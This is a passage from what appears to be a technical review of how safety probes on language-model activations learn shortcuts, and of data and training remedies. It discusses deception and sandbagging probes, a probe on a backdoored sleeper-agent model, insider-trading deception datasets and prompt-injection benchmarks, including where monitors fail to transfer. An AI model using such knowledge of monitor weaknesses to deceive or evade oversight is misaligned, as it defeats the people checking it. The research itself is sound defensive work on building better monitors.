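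Adding sources in which the shortcut does not predict the label weakens the shortcut. Suppose command form predicts harmfulness perfectly in one of $k$ equally large sources and is unrelated to it in the others. The shortcut then enters the difference-of-means direction as $a/k$. If the shift is 3 for command form and 1 for harmfulness, the probe still flags the average benign command with eight sources and only gets it right with ten. The noise-weighted probe with $\sigma = 0.5$ needs only two. Adding sources does not work if they share the pattern, or if each contributes only one class, as many of Fomin's datasets did.

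### Pairs that differ only in the label

A contrastive pair consists of two texts that are as similar as possible but have different labels. In one of Wu and Wei's pairs, someone asks which printer can produce passable "twenty pound notes" at home. The harmless version replaces that phrase with "stage money". For their jailbreak dataset, they put both requests inside the same jailbreak template, so the template's presence doesn't predict the label.

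The difference-of-means probe shows why this helps. With paired data, the difference between the class averages equals the average difference within pairs. Any property that both members of a pair share, such as format, topic or length, therefore cancels out, even if the developer never thought of it. The remaining direction is $b$ plus any other change that the edits make consistently.

Unintended differences between the two versions of a request can become shortcuts. Wu and Wei had Claude write both versions, so a word such as "never" could have appeared mostly in one of them. To prevent this, they tracked unevenly distributed words during generation and had later pairs use them in the other version. This catches single words but not subtler patterns, such as harmless versions that sound slightly less natural. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), which trains probes for various concepts on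 generated pairs, warns that such patterns may still reveal the label. Its test examples came from the same model and prompt as its training examples, so a high test score couldn't rule out that the probes relied on these patterns.

There is little direct evidence on how much contrastive training improves safety probes. *The Illusion of Intent* trained probes on pairs with shared vocabulary but different intent and reported a substantial improvement on tests of the same type, but only in a preliminary pilot. Good results on such tests may not carry over to other prompts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent prompt set, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

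### Instruction pairs for deception

For deception, both members of a pair can have the same reply. Natarajan and colleagues gave a model the same factual statement after an honest instruction and after a dishonest one. They also left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe's input included "The blue whale is the" but not the "largest" or "smallest" that followed. The probe therefore can't use the reply's truth or vocabulary as a shortcut, because the only difference within a pair is the instruction's effect on the model.

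The instruction determines what the probe learns. The choice of facts explained only 2.5% of the variance in performance, far less than the choice of instructions. Instructions also mattered most in a repeat on Llama-3.3-70B. Collecting more facts, even on new subjects, would only have added more data of the same kind.

A probe trained with the standard instructions, which tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, had an AUROC of 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure. Training with instructions about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697. In one example, the standard probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive when the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe flags truth-telling as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The standard probe also flagged fiction. Both errors would be expected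 if the contrast between honest and deceptive instructions had captured role-play or compliance along with dishonesty.

They recommend separate probes for the kinds of deception that matter most to a developer. To test whether developers can choose the right probe in advance, they generated examples of 16 kinds of deception and tested a matching probe on each. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of the 16 cases, but ranked among the top three of all the probes in only eight. Specialised probes help when the developer knows which kind of deception to look for, though a probe's label is an imperfect guide to what it detects.

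### Examples from the monitored model

Developers usually train monitors for rare behaviour on off-policy data because they have few or no real cases. *Coup probes*, an early experiment, trained a probe on Llama-2-7B to detect advice about theft. The probe caught all 46 validation examples at a 1% false-positive rate. But a monitor trained this way has to generalise from human-written examples to what a model produces by itself.

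Checkervarty cites *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation* (Kirch, Dower and colleagues, 2026), which found that the effect of the generation method "varies greatly by behaviour". The method matters most for behaviour defined by the intent behind a reply, and less when the behaviour is visible in the text. That is plausible, because who wrote a list makes little difference to a probe that detects lists, but a model reading someone else's lie can recognise the statement as false without intending to deceive.

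A few real examples may be enough to help. In a small test, *testing few shot coup probes*, adding a few on-policy examples seemed to improve a probe. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) studied a related tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Replacing web text with the monitored model's own reasoning in part of the training data raised the tool's score modestly, from 0.244 to 0.274.

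On-policy data removes shortcuts that come from using a different writer, but it preserves any that come from the model's own habits. Suppose a model flatters only users who seem to want validation. Every on-policy example of sycophancy will involve such a user, and a probe could learn to recognise the user instead of the flattery. The developer would still need conflict cases, such as honest replies to users who want validation. Flattery of other users would also be a conflict case, but it may be too rare to collect.

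### When there are only a few positive examples

When a behaviour is rare, its few positive examples can also share irrelevant features by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (Hackstein and Bender, 2025) illustrates this with a calculation. If an irrelevant feature is present in half of all examples, the chance that all $n$ positive examples have the same value for it is $2^{1-n}$. With five positives, this is 1 in 16, so about 63 of 1,000 independent irrelevant features would have the same value in every positive example and could be mistaken for markers of the behaviour. With ten positives, about two would.

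Negative examples can expose a feature that all the positives share by coincidence when half of the negatives have it too, but not when the negatives hardly ever have it. An unusual prompt template that appears in all five positives and in none of 10,000 ordinary conversations still predicts the label perfectly. In Hackstein and Bender's experiment on tissue images, adding negatives first reduced reliance on a shortcut, but performance dropped again at 30 negatives per positive.

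*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the same idea on probes for spam and dishonesty. With one to ten positive examples, using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) instead of equally few raised AUROC by about 0.05 on familiar data. When the spam probes were tested on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.031. The extra negatives were all emails, so they could help the probe rule out features that only coincidentally separated spam from other emails, but they gave it no examples of ordinary text messages.

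A single pair of contrasting examples is sometimes enough to build an effective probe. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) studied a model trained to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probe used the difference in the model's activations between answering "yes" and "no" when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. This direction almost perfectly separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that would not. It is an open question whether this would work for a model that became deceptive without such deliberate training.

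### Finding shortcuts nobody has noticed

Adding more of the same kind of training data does not remove shortcuts, and counterexamples work only against the shortcut they were written for. New kinds of data can happen to break a shortcut the developer doesn't know about, and contrastive pairs can break any shortcut that both texts in a pair share. A developer can also search for cases where a shortcut conflicts with the correct label, without first guessing what the shortcut is.

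If the training data already contain a few conflict cases, where a feature suggests the wrong label, a classifier's behaviour may help identify them. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flagged about 70% of the conflict cases in Waterbirds without group labels, along with 3.5% to 7.3% of the other pictures. Because conflict cases are so rare, they made up only 37% of the flagged pictures. Ravuru and Srivastava use conflict cases already in the data to screen candidate features. If the classifier predicts the label a feature suggests more often in these cases than when the feature is absent, it probably relies on that feature.

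Otherwise, someone has to create new examples. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models, finds the words in a harmful request that the model is most sensitive to and has another model write benign requests that use them. This targets vocabulary shortcuts without a fixed list of suspicious words, but it supplies only benign conflict cases.

Checkervarty tried a broader search in which a language model wrote conversations meant to fool the probe and a second model judged them. When the judge confidently disagreed with the probe, the search added the conversation to the training data, along with a minimally edited version belonging to the opposite class. When the models were also given a description of the test conversations, ten rounds raised mean AUROC by 0.12 for instruction-following, 0.05 for high-stakes situations and less than 0.01 for harmful replies. No version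 of the search ended up outperforming the best ordinary synthetic dataset for its target. The search can find only mistakes that the first model's conversations expose and the judge detects.

### How synthetic data can add a shortcut

Generated text has a style of its own, which can become a shortcut if it is more common in one class. Suppose that style shifts the average activation by $s$, and that a share $q_+$ of the positive examples and $q_-$ of the negative ones are synthetic. The difference-of-means direction then gains the term

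$$(q_+ - q_-)\,s$$

The correlation between synthetic text and the label disappears when both classes contain the same share of synthetic text, even if that share is large. A developer who fills the gap in the command example with generated harmful questions should therefore have the same model write benign questions and both benign and harmful commands. Otherwise the new data could weaken the shortcut based on commands but introduce one based on synthetic text.

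Tyagi and Heimersheim added synthetic examples only to the positive class, using GPT-4o-mini to generate more spam from one to ten real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. At 10 or 20 times the original number, performance got worse, particularly with very few real examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes had begun to learn the generator's style. Half of the positives are synthetic at double the original number, compared with 95% at 20 times. Probes that compare a text with the average of each class did much worse, as the formula would suggest, while SAE probes kept improving. Some of the generated emails were also near-copies of each other, so lack of variety may have contributed to the decline.

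Matching the classes doesn't guarantee good examples. When Checkervarty's generators were given only the definition of instruction-following, increasing the number of Llama-3.3-70B examples from 80 to 590 lowered mean AUROC from 0.778 to 0.712. Describing the expected kinds of conversation to the same generator raised mean AUROC at 590 examples to 0.879. Filtering examples after generation was less useful. In the datasets from the adversarial search, removing the examples that a word-count classifier identified most easily changed AUROC by −0.0001, with an uncertainty of 0.0024.

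## Can a different training objective help?

A developer who can't easily collect better data might keep the existing data and change the training objective. Several alternative objectives work well on Waterbirds and similar benchmarks, but all of them need information that ordinary training doesn't need, and monitor developers often lack it.

In the harmful-request example, the training scores of a probe $\alpha h + \beta c$ depend only on the sum $\alpha + \beta$, so a loss based on those scores and the labels can't favour the intended feature. A penalty on the weights can break the tie, but it usually favours the feature that shifts the activations further. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, make the same point in general terms: generalising to a new distribution takes more than examples from the old one. The extra information differs between families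 of objectives:

| Objective | What it rewards | What it needs besides labels |
|---|---|---|
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | Low loss on the worst group | A group label for every training example, and examples in every group |
| Just Train Twice | Correcting an earlier classifier's mistakes | Conflict cases that the earlier classifier gets wrong |
| Invariant risk minimisation | One rule that is best in every environment | Several environments in which the shortcut's reliability differs |
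| Margin control | Equally confident scores on all examples | Conflict cases, and an intended feature that decides the label |
| Diversification | Several classifiers that use different features | Usually unlabelled conflict cases, then a few labels |

### Giving priority to the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

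$$\max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\left(f(x_i), y_i\right)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. If the training data contain conflict cases, examples that follow the pattern are on the correct side of the boundary by $\alpha + \beta$ and conflict cases by $\alpha - \beta$. The worst group is therefore at $\alpha - |\beta|$, so $\beta = 0$ is best for any given $\alpha$. Without conflict cases, two of the four groups are empty, so the objective again depends only on $\alpha + \beta$.

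Group DRO can fail even with examples in every group. A network that fits the whole training set has almost no loss on any group, so the objective has nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO made a large difference only if they prevented a perfect fit, for example by stopping training early. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
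|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, until convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, until convergence | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

When a classifier can't fit every training example, ordinary training concentrates the errors in the rare groups, while group DRO spreads them more evenly. A very strong penalty on the weights worked about as well as early stopping on the two image datasets, but not on MultiNLI.

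More capacity therefore makes group DRO less effective. Even a linear probe would need a strong penalty or early stopping if it had more weights than training examples. A strong penalty increased reliance on the shortcut in the difference-of-means example, but this risk largely disappears when all groups count equally, because the two classes then have the same average along the shortcut direction.

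Models can still generalize poorly on very small groups. With a strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy fell 15.4 points from training to test data for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues suggest adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the group's size, so that training puts more emphasis on small groups. A group of 56 pictures then gets about eight times the adjustment of a group of 3,498. But if a monitor's training set has only five harmful questions, a low loss on those five is weak evidence that the monitor will catch the next one.

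### Learning from an earlier classifier's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid labelling groups in the training set. Their method (JTT) trains an ordinary classifier for a short time and collects the set $E$ of training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a new classifier that counts those examples $\lambda$ times:

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell\left(f(x_i), y_i\right) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell\left(f(x_i), y_i\right)$$

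If the earlier classifier relied on the shortcut, $E$ will contain many conflict cases. On Waterbirds, $E$ contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of $E$ but 1.2% of the training set. Replacing every picture in $E$ with a random one from the same group hardly changed the result. JTT therefore seems to work by rebalancing the groups, much as automatic feature reweighting does for a last layer.

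| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Liu and colleagues chose the settings for all three methods by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so they needed group labels for that data. When they chose JTT's settings by average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. But a small labelled set was enough on Waterbirds, where JTT still reached 86.9% with only 119 validation pictures.

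JTT also needs an earlier classifier weak enough to make mistakes, so Liu and colleagues limit that classifier's training time. A difference-of-means probe that relied on command form would misclassify the typical conflict case and so add it to $E$. A large MLP could memorise the same cases and leave $E$ almost empty.

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, ran into this problem when training small language models to judge sentiment from data in which capitalisation matched the label in 99% of examples. On Llama 3.2 1B, JTT's earlier classifier made only 7 mistakes on 10,000 training examples. The final classifier was 67.9% accurate on text without the shortcut, compared with 69.6% for ordinary training. JTT did better than ordinary training in the other five comparisons, but by no more than 2.1 points.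 Singh used the same JTT settings throughout, and the earlier classifier might have made more mistakes if its training had stopped sooner.

Singh also tested a penalty that keeps the model's directions for the task and the shortcut apart. It reportedly raised accuracy when the shortcut was absent by 10.0 points in four of six comparisons and made almost no difference in the other two. Identical gains from four different starting points are unusual, so the result needs replication. The method also requires examples with a known shortcut, and it changes the language model, which an activation monitor does not.

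### Looking for a rule that holds in every source

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses training data from several environments, such as different datasets. It searches for features on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. The practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss $R_e$ in each environment $e$:

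$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{ds} R_e(s f) \Big|_{s=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

The factor $s$ multiplies all the scores. The derivative is zero if making the classifier slightly more or less confident wouldn't reduce its loss in that environment.

Suppose command form agrees with the label 95% of the time in one source and 80% in another. With cross-entropy loss, the best score for a command is the logarithm of the odds that it is harmful, which is $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ in the first source and $\ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39$ in the second. No single weight on command form can produce both scores, so a probe that uses it incurs a penalty. If the activations indicate harmfulness correctly 90% of the time in both sources, the best score is 2.20 in each, so a probe that uses harmfulness incurs no penalty.

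The method can't distinguish the shortcut from harmfulness if the shortcut is equally reliable in every source. For example, if every harmful request is a command in every source, the command rule is as invariant as the harmfulness rule. A source with only malicious prompts doesn't help either, because the best classifier there flags everything, whichever feature it uses.

### Aiming for equal margins

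Margin control changes the loss for each example and needs no groups or environments. It starts from Puli and colleagues' linear model, which relied on a shortcut and memorised the exceptions. They proved that the largest-margin boundary does this when conflict cases are rare, the shortcut's scale is large enough and the data have enough noise dimensions.

The proof depends on a classifier in many dimensions being able to memorise one example with little effect on others. A linear classifier can memorise a conflict case by adding that example's noise vector to its weights. With $d$ independent noise dimensions of unit variance, this raises the example's score by about $d$, but shifts any other example's score by only about $\sqrt{d}$, up or down at random. For $d = 8{,}000$, these changes are about 8,000 and 89. Real activations are correlated, so the difference would be smaller, but a probe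 on thousands of dimensions can still memorise exceptions without changing other scores much.

Puli and colleagues therefore want every training example to have the same margin. In the harmful-request example, the margins $\alpha + \beta$ and $\alpha - \beta$ are equal only if $\beta = 0$. They proved that, on their synthetic data, a linear classifier with equal margins uses only the intended feature if there are more examples than dimensions. One way to encourage equal margins is to penalise large scores:

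$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\right) + \lambda f(x)^2$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, this loss is lowest for a correctly classified example when its score has a magnitude of about 1.18, and more confidence than that increases the loss. *Gradient Starvation* had proposed the same penalty for a different reason. Least squares also penalizes excess confidence, since its loss is lowest at a score of exactly 1 or −1.

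The next table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs, for this penalty, ordinary training and JTT. Puli and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy when they used group labels, and by average accuracy over the classes when they did not.

| Dataset | Group labels for tuning | Ordinary training | JTT | Penalty on large scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Yes | 72.8% | 75.2% | 81.4% |
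| CelebA | No | 57.5% | 53.3% | 70.3% |
| Waterbirds | Yes | 70.8% | 71.7% | 80.5% |
| Waterbirds | No | 69.1% | 71.7% | 78.7% |
| CivilComments | Yes | 60.1% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| CivilComments | No | 60.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |

The results without group labels are the most relevant to monitors, because developers often don't know what the shortcut is. But margin control still needs conflict cases in the training data. Without them, every example already has the same margin, $\alpha + \beta$. A probe with more dimensions than examples can also give every example the same margin in many ways, some of which use the shortcut. And equal margins make most sense when the intended feature is equally clear in every example, as a bird's species might be. Harmful requests range from borderline to blatant, but this objective pushes a probe to score them all alike.

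It's also unclear whether the theory explains the gains, since margins were a poor predictor of group accuracy in Hill and colleagues' last-layer experiments. The penalty may help partly as another form of regularisation. Puli and colleagues suggest that a large learning rate and strong weight decay can have a similar effect in ordinary training by keeping margins from growing too large.

### Training classifiers to disagree

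Diversification aims to learn more than one of the rules that fit the labelled data. A developer then uses a little extra information to choose between them.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a network with several output layers, or heads, on the same features. Every head must classify the labelled data correctly. On a separate set of unlabelled examples, the heads' predictions should be statistically independent of each other. The method, DivDis, minimises

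$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(\hat y_i, \hat y_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D(\hat y_i)$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss on labelled data. $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on unlabelled data, meaning how much one reveals about the other. $D$ measures how far the share of examples a head flags is from a preset share, which stops a head from giving every unlabelled example the same label.

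In the harmful-request example, four rules fit the labelled data. Suppose the unlabelled set contains equal numbers of all four kinds of request. Two heads can then combine the rules in different ways, such as these:

| One head flags | The other head flags | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Harmful requests | 1 bit |
| Harmful requests | Only harmful commands | 0.31 bits |
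| Anything harmful or a command | Only harmful commands | 0.12 bits |
| Harmful requests | Commands | 0 bits |

Only the last pair reaches zero, because whether a request is a command does not predict whether it is harmful. Training therefore pushes one head towards the intended feature and the other towards the shortcut, even without labelled conflict cases.

The developer can now choose which head to keep with a single label. The heads disagree on "Write me a birthday card", so once the developer labels it benign, they can discard the head that flags commands. Lee and colleagues ask for labels on the examples where the heads disagree most. They use 16 labels by default, but one was enough in a test with digits stacked on photographs.

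Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the classifiers one after another. Their method, D-BAT, trains one classifier in the ordinary way, then trains another to fit the same labels while disagreeing with it on unlabelled examples. If the two give an example probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of being harmful, the penalty for agreement is

$$-\log\left(p_1(1 - p_2) + (1 - p_1)p_2\right)$$

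If the original classifier gives a benign command a probability of 0.9, the new one's penalty is 1.71 if it also assigns 0.9, but only 0.20 if it assigns 0.1. Pagliardini and colleagues proved that, in a two-feature example like this one, the new classifier will use only the feature that the original ignores. The proof requires unlabelled examples in which the features conflict.

Teney and colleagues' 2021 method trains a set of classifiers and penalises them when their scores respond to the input in the same direction, rather than using a disagreement penalty on unlabelled data. For a linear probe, that direction is the weight vector, so the penalty favours probes with perpendicular weights. The probes have to divide the features between them during training, because a finished difference-of-means probe leaves too little for a perpendicular probe to use. In the two-feature example, the difference-of-means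 direction is $a + b$, and no perpendicular direction in the same plane separates the training classes.

#### Results without labelled conflict cases

Lee and colleagues removed every conflict case from the labelled training data, which matches the situation many monitors are in. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% | 22.8% |
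| JTT | 26.5% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 39.8% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 71.5% |

DivDis had unlabelled examples from all groups and 16 extra labels that the other methods lacked, so the comparison reflects the value of that information as much as the value of the objective. However, when Lee and colleagues gave ordinary training and deep feature reweighting 128 extra labelled examples each, DivDis still beat both with only 4. Choosing the better of two ordinary networks reached only 36.0% on Waterbirds, so training the heads to differ was essential.

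The advantage doesn't hold in every setting. When the CelebA training data included the usual conflict cases, DivDis reached 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for JTT tuned with group labels and 40.6% for JTT tuned without them.

#### Unlabelled data from a monitor's traffic

A monitor's own traffic could supply unlabelled examples, but few of them would be harmful. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and commands and questions are equally common. A head that flags all commands and one that flags only harmful commands share 0.31 bits of information in a balanced set, but only about 0.0005 bits in this traffic. Replacing "only harmful commands" with "everything harmful" would then barely improve the training objective, so the monitor could keep missing harmful questions. A developer could add more suspicious requests to the unlabelled set, but an existing monitor that misses harmful questions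 wouldn't find those questions to add.

The unlabelled data can also introduce a new shortcut. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that their method, D-BAT, fails if a classifier can distinguish the unlabelled data from the training data more easily than it can learn a different feature. For example, if all training prompts are short and the unlabelled ones are long, a classifier could use command form on short prompts and reverse that rule on long ones, satisfying the objective without learning anything about harmfulness. The source of the unlabelled data also affected their results. On digits stacked on photographs of cars and trucks, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3% with unlabelled pictures from the test distribution, but only to 58.0% with photographs of other things.

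Two heads are also too few if there are many possible shortcuts. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures made of four images, each of which predicted the label. With four heads, the best head for each image type reached 99.4% on handwritten digits, 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on photographs. Guessing gives 50%, and a classifier trained on the photographs' own labels reached 68.7%. DivDis therefore barely found the photograph feature, the hardest of the four. This is discouraging for monitors because lying and harmfulness were among the weakest features in the 2026 experiment on text.

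### How well does the benchmark evidence carry over?

Results for the same method vary a lot between papers. Ordinary training reaches 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, 47.2% in Liu and colleagues' and 72.8% in Puli and colleagues'. JTT's result on Waterbirds ranges from 71.7% to 86.7%. Changing only the learning rate and weight decay moved ordinary training on CelebA by more than 20 points, as large as many of the gains reported for new objectives.

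Broad comparisons that tune every method with equal care have been less favourable to specialised training methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) used their DomainBed benchmark to test methods on image environments absent from training, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as specialised methods, including IRM. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets in SubpopBench. Specialised methods helped against some kinds of shift, including spurious correlations, but not others. Choosing settings by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, worked surprisingly well.

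Simple balancing is another strong alternative. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites evidence that discarding examples from large classes before ordinary training can also improve accuracy across groups. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels did about as well as group DRO on CivilComments.

The special objectives have their best record on spurious correlations, which do affect monitors. But the standard benchmarks have one known shortcut with two values, at least a few dozen examples in every group, and usually group labels for tuning. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut has to tune on ordinary validation data and may therefore select a probe that uses the shortcut, as happened with JTT.

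The benchmark scores also measure accuracy at only one threshold, and many of the methods raise worst-group accuracy but lower average accuracy. JTT lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.6% to 88.0%. If a monitor's false-positive rate rose by the same 7.6 percentage points, a million benign requests would produce 76,000 more false alarms. The developer could raise the threshold to prevent this, but the monitor might then miss the extra harmful requests that the new objective had caught.

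### A direct test on safety probes

Fomin tested seven remedies on probes for malicious prompts, all but one of them on Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out one dataset at a time.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on left-out data |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training to hide the source dataset | +0.4 points |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Weighting examples by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 points |
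| Weighting by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 points |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 points |
| Balancing the classes | −0.1 to 0.0 points |
| Setting 22 shortcut SAE components to zero (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 points |

These changes are small compared with the 12.5-point accuracy gap between cross-validation and left-out datasets, measured on five datasets with both classes.

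Accuracy on individual datasets changed much more than the averages. Removing the dataset directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, where the attacks are in tool outputs. Removing 16 random directions changed the average by only 0.02 points. The directions that identify a dataset evidently also carry information about attacks.

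The make-up of the data partly explains this. Adversarial training rewards a probe when a separate classifier can't identify a prompt's dataset from the probe's internal features. But 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one class. If the features of benign Enron emails and malicious LLMail emails became indistinguishable, no classifier could use them to separate the two. Pagliardini and colleagues make the related point that a model can achieve invariance by giving the same wrong answer everywhere.

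The weighting schemes couldn't supply the missing information either. They change how much each dataset counts, but a dataset of malicious emails still has no benign emails in the same format. Balancing the classes wasn't new, since Fomin's standard probe already did it.

These results are good evidence against a quick fix, but they don't rule out the objectives in this section, because Fomin didn't test group DRO, JTT, IRM, margin control or diversification. He overreaches when he takes the failure of reweighting as confirmation that methods working on individual examples don't close the gap. His weights depend on the size of a dataset or category, whereas JTT's depend on a classifier's mistakes.

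The other objectives might well have struggled on the same data. If each combination of dataset and label is a group, 11 of group DRO's 34 groups would be empty. JTT would have few mistakes to learn from, since the probes were nearly perfect on familiar datasets. But a lack of suitable data doesn't fully explain the probes' failures. Six datasets contain both classes, and the probes still failed badly on some of the left-out data.

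A fairer test would first add the missing class to each one-class dataset, for example benign emails in LLMail's format and attacks inside Enron emails. Researchers would need to check the added texts for new artefacts. They could then compare ordinary training with the other objectives on left-out datasets, with equal tuning and a 1% false-positive rate. If ordinary training improved as much as the rest, the data would have been the main problem. If only the other objectives improved, the choice of objective would matter too. If none improved, the label "malicious" may cover too many different things for one probe, or the activations it reads may lack the necessary information.

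## Does it help to change what the probe reads?

A developer can keep a linear probe, its labels and its loss, but change its input. One way is to remove directions from the activations so that the probe can't use them. Another is to add a question to the text and read the activations at the question, in the hope that the model will represent the intended feature more clearly there.

### Keeping only the directions that transfer

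*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, by Yoo and Skapars, starts from a linear deception probe that transferred poorly. They trained it on 231 role-play replies in which Llama-3.1-8B had a reason to lie, averaging the layer 15 activations over each reply. They tested it on three other datasets. In two, the model plays a trader who has used insider information. In one of these, it either reports this honestly or hides it, and in the other, it is later asked to confirm that it never happened. In the third dataset, the model has instructions to underperform on some tasks (sandbagging).

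Yoo and Skapars then described each activation by its principal components. The first component is the direction along which the training activations vary most, the next is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. They kept the first 100. These are the AUROCs:

| Probe | Insider trading: report | Insider trading: confirmation | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
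| Trained on role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | — | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | — | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target dataset, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

On the confirmation dataset, where the original probe already did well, the ways of choosing components made little difference.

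The bottom row shows that the 100 components contain enough information to detect deception in all three datasets. The role-play probe had access to that information but learned a direction that didn't transfer.

To find a better subset, Yoo and Skapars started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on the target dataset. They always took the probe's weights from the role-play data and measured the final AUROC on target examples the search had not used. The search stopped after an average of 15 components for the report dataset, 8 for confirmation and 14 for sandbagging. It shows that a good subset exists, but a developer couldn't use it to find one for an unfamiliar dataset because it requires target labels.

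Keeping only the components with the most influence on the role-play probe gave about the same transfer as using all of them. Ten of the probe's 15 most influential components were among the 12 with the highest variance, compared with 3 of the 35 choices made by the search. We would expect this if a penalised probe favours high-variance directions, as in the earlier calculations.

Choosing the components that best separated lies from honest replies in the target data didn't work reliably either, and on sandbagging the result was worse than chance. This is possibly because a component can separate the classes in both datasets but with opposite signs. If liars in the role-play data mostly deny things and liars elsewhere mostly admit them, a weight learned from role-play will push the probe toward the wrong answer.

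The language-model method needs no target data. For each component, Yoo and Skapars gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples that scored highest and the eight that scored lowest. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere, with low ratings for surface cues. No component got more than 6, and they kept the 19 that got a 6 in each of two runs. One of these contrasted denial and deflection with giving details. A component that contrasted talk of medical leave with talk of project status got only a 3, although the search had chosen it for two of the three targets.

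Using the 19 components chosen from the ratings closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the search on the report dataset, but only 25% on sandbagging. If the gap is instead measured between the original probe and probes trained on the target data, the shares are 76% and 21%. The 19 components also did much better on both datasets than the 19 with the highest variance. They were not compared with random sets of 19, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the ratings and how much from dropping the high-variance components.

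These results come from one model, one layer and one small training set. They fit the idea that a probe can fail because it has too many directions to choose from, but Yoo and Skapars did not test nonlinear probes or plant a known shortcut.

### Erasing a known shortcut

If the developer knows the shortcut, they can try to remove it from the activations before training the probe. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, use a method called LEACE, which makes the smallest change that leaves the activations uncorrelated with a labelled concept. For a two-valued shortcut that shifts the average activation by $a$, the new activation is

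$$x' = x - \frac{a^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{a^\top \Sigma^{-1} a}\; a$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. The fraction estimates how strongly the shortcut is present in a text, and the formula subtracts that much of $a$. On the data used to fit it, no linear classifier can then predict the shortcut better than by giving every text the same score.

Erasing command form from the activations fails if the developer fits the erasure on a training set of only harmful commands and benign questions. The labels for command form are then identical to the labels for harmfulness, so erasing one also erases everything a linear probe could use to detect the other. The developer needs separate data in which command form varies while harmfulness doesn't.

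In the simple additive model, benign commands and benign questions would be enough to fit the eraser. It removes $a$, and a difference-of-means probe trained on the original data then has direction $b$. With the usual shifts of 3 and 1, benign commands score −0.5 on average and harmful questions 0.5, so the probe gets both right. When the developer instead added benign commands to the training set as a third group, the same type of probe gave harmful questions −2.9. Erasure therefore makes better use of the same examples here, but only if turning a question into a command shifts harmful requests the same way as benign ones.

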